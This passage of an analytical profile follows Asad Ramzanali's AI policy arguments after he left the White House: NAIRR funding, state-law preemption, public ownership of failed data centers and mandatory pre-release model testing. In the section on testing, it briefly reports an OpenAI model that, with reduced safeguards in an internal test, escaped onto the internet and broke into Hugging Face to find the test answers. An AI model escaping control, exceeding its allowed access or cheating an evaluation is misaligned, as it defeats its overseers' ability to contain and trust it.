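The pilot is small. For fiscal year 2026, the Senate's appropriations committee directed $30 million to it and the House's committee $25 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSF had planned to spend about $636 million on AI in 2024, so even the Senate's figure is less than a twentieth of that. Commerce could give a single chip project a hundred times the Senate's figure before it needed the president's approval. These sums exclude the value of contributed computing time, so they understate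 what researchers receive.

The pilot continued after the order that started it was no longer in force, and appropriators from both parties supported it. At the start of January 2026, though, Congress had still not settled its budget for the year, and NSF was operating on temporary funding that ran until January 30.

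## How has Ramzanali described and built on this work since leaving?

By then Ramzanali was arguing for NAIRR from outside government. Since moving to Vanderbilt he has testified to both houses of Congress and given several long interviews, mostly about how to regulate AI and how companies are paying for it. He rarely mentions OSTP. The only direct remarks about the office found so far are a 2025 passage on its AI Aspirations conference and a 2026 recollection of Prabhakar. His other remarks cover subjects that OSTP also dealt with, but may or may not match what he argued for in the White House.

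### A year after AI Aspirations

On June 4, 2025, Ramzanali testified before the House subcommittee on communications and technology, on which Eshoo sat while he worked for her. In his written statement, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025), he argues that the United States will not keep its lead over China just by building bigger AI models. He says the country also needs publicly funded research, new companies and wide access to the technology, and has to limit the harm.

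Ramzanali used the AI Aspirations conference as his example of research that serves the public but that companies have little reason to fund. He said OSTP held it to show "several big visions," and cited those on medicine, education and weather. He didn't say whether he had helped plan the conference.

He also repeated Prabhakar's 2024 comparison between China's 10% increase in public research funding and the cuts in the United States. He put the American cut, outside defense, at 10% as well. He said the government had invested $3 billion in AI research in fiscal year 2024, which he considered far too little. He noted that some people recommend about ten times as much, but did not propose a figure of his own.

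Part of Ramzanali's argument for public money was that even the largest American universities can't afford the computing that AI research now demands. He called NAIRR "a solution for this problem" but acknowledged that it was still a small pilot.

Ramzanali used the CHIPS Act to illustrate his method of dividing AI into four layers: applications, the models under them, the cloud data centers that run the models, and chips. Each layer has its own policy problems, and he thinks most of them have known solutions. Dividing the chip layer further, into design, manufacturing, and packaging and testing, showed that manufacturing was concentrating in Taiwan. Congress responded with industrial policy, meaning direct government support for a chosen industry. He credited Congress and didn't mention any role of his own, though he had worked on Capitol Hill and then at OSTP while the law took shape.

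He said even less about OSTP in the hearing room. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, *AI in the Everyday* (2025), he introduced himself by saying he had worked "in government," and nobody asked about the White House. He defended other work from the Biden years, including the broadband program's preference for fiber. When Representative Nanette Barragán raised weather warnings, he said that AI forecasting systems learn partly from data a federal agency collects from sources such as ocean buoys, and that cuts to science agencies worried him. Prabhakar had argued at AI Aspirations that better weather models depend on sensor data. He may have picked up the point at OSTP or known it independently.

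### "Normal" technology

Ramzanali's written statement calls AI a "normal" technology that needs normal regulation. The phrase "normal technology" comes from computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who use it to describe AI today, to predict how it will develop, and to recommend how society should respond. Ramzanali mainly drew on the recommendation. If AI resembles earlier powerful technologies, Congress can adapt the kinds of laws it already knows how to write.

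Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, questioned the word "normal." He told Ramzanali, "I wish I understood what you meant by that," and asked how Congress could treat something so complex as normal. Ramzanali replied that AI is powerful and would have important effects, particularly in science. He meant only that lawmakers could look to precedent and use the policy tools they already had.

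His main precedent was the railroads. In the 19th century they charged farmers more for short hauls than they charged large companies for long ones. States banned the practice, courts struck down the state laws, and in 1887 Congress passed a national ban and created a commission to regulate the railroads. By 1900 six railroad companies controlled 90% of the market for anthracite coal, and in 1906 Congress made railroads sell their coal holdings. Ramzanali likened coal to chips and the railroads to cloud computing. Elsewhere in his statement he said the three largest cloud companies also design chips, develop models and control important applications.

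The railroad story supports his claim that regulation need not stop an industry from growing. It is less helpful on timing, because Congress acted about twenty years after farmers began to organize, and he did not explain why there would be as much time to regulate AI.

### State laws or one federal rule

Most of the argument at the hearing was about a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House had just passed as part of a budget bill. Ramzanali opposed it because Congress had created nothing to replace the state protections. He told the subcommittee about a company whose résumé-screening software had filtered out women applying for computer science jobs, and said that transparency laws help people discover such problems. He would accept a federal law that overrode state laws if it offered reasonable protections in the same area.

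Broadband Breakfast's *House Panel Divided on 10-Year AI Moratorium* (2025) reported that the witnesses were split. Two of them disagreed, while the witnesses from Nvidia and DeepSig, a wireless software company, took no clear side. Chip Pickering, a former Republican congressman who runs INCOMPAS, a trade group for network and technology companies, argued for the moratorium. He said that states had introduced about 1,000 AI bills. A large company can afford lawyers in every state, but a startup that wants to sell nationally cannot. As a precedent, he said that Congress had temporarily barred certain taxes on the internet in the 1990s, extended that ban twice and then made it permanent, and that online commerce had flourished.

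The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Richard Hudson, credited light regulation with the rise of the internet and wanted the same for AI. Jay Obernolte, another Republican, said it made no sense for the bill to spend $500 million on AI for federal agencies if the agencies then had to navigate 50 sets of rules.

In his written statement, Ramzanali had already addressed complaints about the number of state bills, pointing out that the laws states had actually passed did things like prevent scams and protect renters from price-setting software. That is a good reply to the complaint about numbers, though a startup would still bear the cost of following even a few conflicting laws. But that cost is an argument for a federal rule, and the House had passed only the ban. Peters, who agreed that the country needed one national standard, laughed at the idea that a ten-year pause showed urgency. He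 wanted Congress to pass a standard before its term ended.

Ramzanali was less sure about the details. He had agreed with another member that the ban would wipe out existing protections. When Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican who was chairing by then, objected that it covered only new state laws, he said he would have to read it more closely and that courts might take a while to settle the question. He may have conceded too much, because Obernolte had said earlier that day that the ban covered the enforcement of state AI regulation, with an exception for laws not aimed narrowly at AI. Under that description, it would also have applied to existing AI laws.

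### Failed data centers as public computing

In spring 2026 Ramzanali gave a series of interviews about *After the AI Crash*, his report on what Congress should do if investment in AI collapses. One of its proposals returns to NAIRR. Many new data centers belong to separate companies set up to own a single site, or to smaller cloud providers with heavy debts. If some of these owners failed, the government could buy the buildings and chips cheaply and run them as a public computing service.

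Ramzanali told Justin Hendrix in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) that the government already has the skills for this. He said the Energy Department's national laboratories run their own data centers, and NSF, through NAIRR, knows how to allocate computing time among researchers. On an investors' call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he added that unused chips lose their value. He wanted public money to keep supporting research on new drugs and on forecasts accurate to a city block a month ahead. Both aims recall AI Aspirations, though he didn't mention the conference.

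Owning the hardware would be a much larger undertaking than allocating computing time on a small pilot. Congressional committees proposed at most $30 million for NAIRR in 2026, while Meta's data center in Louisiana, one of Ramzanali's examples, is a $27 billion facility. Even at a steep discount, someone would have to pay for electricity, staff and eventually new chips. The proposal is more plausible for a few sites near national laboratories than for a large number of sites.

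In these interviews, Ramzanali sharply criticized government but didn't direct any of that criticism at OSTP. He called the response to the 2008 financial crisis too technocratic. He complained to The Capitol Forum that one of its main products was a council of agency heads who had to meet a few times a year and write a report. OSTP also did much of its work through councils of agencies, but he didn't make the comparison. Washington Monthly introduced him by his White House title but, like the other interviewers, talked with him only about the report.

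In explaining his frustration with the slow pace of technology policy, Ramzanali told Hendrix, "I have written many bills for members that went nowhere." His official biography had mentioned only the bills that became law. The remark supports the reading that "authored" meant drafting text for members of Congress earlier in his career, and suggests that his bills often failed.

### From reporting to testing

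The 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on their largest models and share the results of their own safety tests. Ramzanali went further in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on July 30, 2026, arguing that government agencies should test models themselves before release and that companies should have to address the dangers found (Ramzanali, 2026, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*).

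He based this mostly on cyberattacks. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into at least eight American phone and internet carriers, largely by using stolen passwords and known flaws. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude Code tool to automate most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets. In July 2026, an OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards in an internal test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

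At the time, companies tested their models voluntarily, and agencies published advice and made individual arrangements with them. Ramzanali called this "insufficient" for the risks of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He said the agencies doing the tests should be able to work with the operators of power grids, phone networks and similar systems to fix weaknesses before a model is released.

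He wanted the same tests for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but said the rules must not amount to a ban on them. He argued that open models help smaller companies compete, researchers study AI, and defenders respond to attacks. On the last point, he cited a CNBC report that a Chinese model had stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

The proposal's remedies are hardest to work out for open models. A company that runs its own model can add filters after release or cut off a dangerous user, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Ramzanali said the remedies would have to differ, but he didn't say what they would be for an open model that failed badly. If retraining didn't help, the government might have to choose between allowing a dangerous release and blocking it. He also didn't name a testing agency or a threshold for which models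 the tests would cover.

### What changed between the testimonies

In 2025 Ramzanali had asked Congress to enforce existing laws, leave states free to act and pass new laws where there were gaps. Most of his examples were harms to consumers, workers and competition. He did not propose general testing before release. He came closest when he agreed, in answer to Barragán, that emergency systems can endanger lives if they are poorly tested or introduced too quickly.

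By 2026 he had added severe security risks to his list and was calling for a government check before release instead of enforcement afterward. He doesn't present this as a change of mind in his Senate testimony. The AI-enabled attacks he describes there all came to light after the 2025 hearing, so they probably explain much of the shift. But the 2025 hearing was about everyday uses of AI, and he may already have favored testing and had no reason to bring it up.

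Ramzanali still used the four layers, looked for lessons in the history of regulation, and defended local power. This time he wanted towns to keep the right to block data centers, and suggested that companies pay a minimum fee to towns that accepted them, as cable companies do.

Ramzanali doesn't discuss the 2023 order in the main text of either testimony, even though it was an obvious precedent for the second. He may have seen little to gain from reminding Republican committee chairs of a Biden policy that Trump had revoked. His support for mandatory testing is not evidence that he pressed for it inside the White House.

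### Would testing protect the big companies?

Pickering's 2025 warning about European regulation is also an objection to the new proposal. He told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that new entrants suffer most if a "gatekeeper" has to check them, because big companies have the money and staff to manage the process. A startup that must wait months for a government test could run out of money, while the same wait would barely affect Google.

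Ramzanali could answer that most startups build products on other companies' models and would never need to submit one of their own. He argues that the model companies are gatekeepers themselves. In the Senate testimony, he describes how Anthropic restricted Windsurf, a coding startup, from using its Claude models when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the startup. Anthropic also sold a competing coding tool. He wants Congress to consider banning unreasonable discrimination of that kind. According to a summary of his interview on the podcast AI Risk Reward (2026), he also calls for independent evaluation of models in place of companies' self-reported figures.

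That answers Pickering only if the tests are quick and apply to a few very capable models. The 2023 order's computing-power threshold spared most small developers. A testing law would need a similar threshold, and probably a deadline for the government to finish testing.

### Great aspirations and regulatory debt

Three weeks after the Senate hearing, the Roosevelt Institute published its interview with Ramzanali. Asked what gave him hope, he said that Prabhakar would often tell people, "A great nation should have great aspirations." He then named better health, a cleaner environment and a sensible energy system as things that technology should help the country achieve. The saying fits the name of the 2024 conference, and his quoting it suggests that he admired how she thought about the job. He did not describe anything they had done together.

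In December 2026, he returned to the subject of law with *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), which adapts the software term "technical debt." Programmers in a hurry take shortcuts that each make later work slower, until the team has to stop and rebuild. Regulatory debt builds up in the same way when the government applies laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing new ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores and cloud computing, all of which AI now depends on. They want Congress to rebuild the system and create a new expert agency.

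This is slightly at odds with the 2025 testimony, in which Ramzanali praised officials for stretching old laws to cover AI, citing examples such as the Federal Communications Commission's use of a 1991 telemarketing law against calls made with AI-generated voices. He also asked for new laws then, so the two positions are compatible, but he now put much more weight on the drawbacks of relying on old ones. The reporting duty in Biden's order, which relied on a Korean War-era law, would also seem to count as regulatory debt, but that is an inference from the definition. When Ramzanali and Lenhart introduce the term, they criticize Washington's current rush to regulate and the decades of neglect before it, without singling out the Biden White House.
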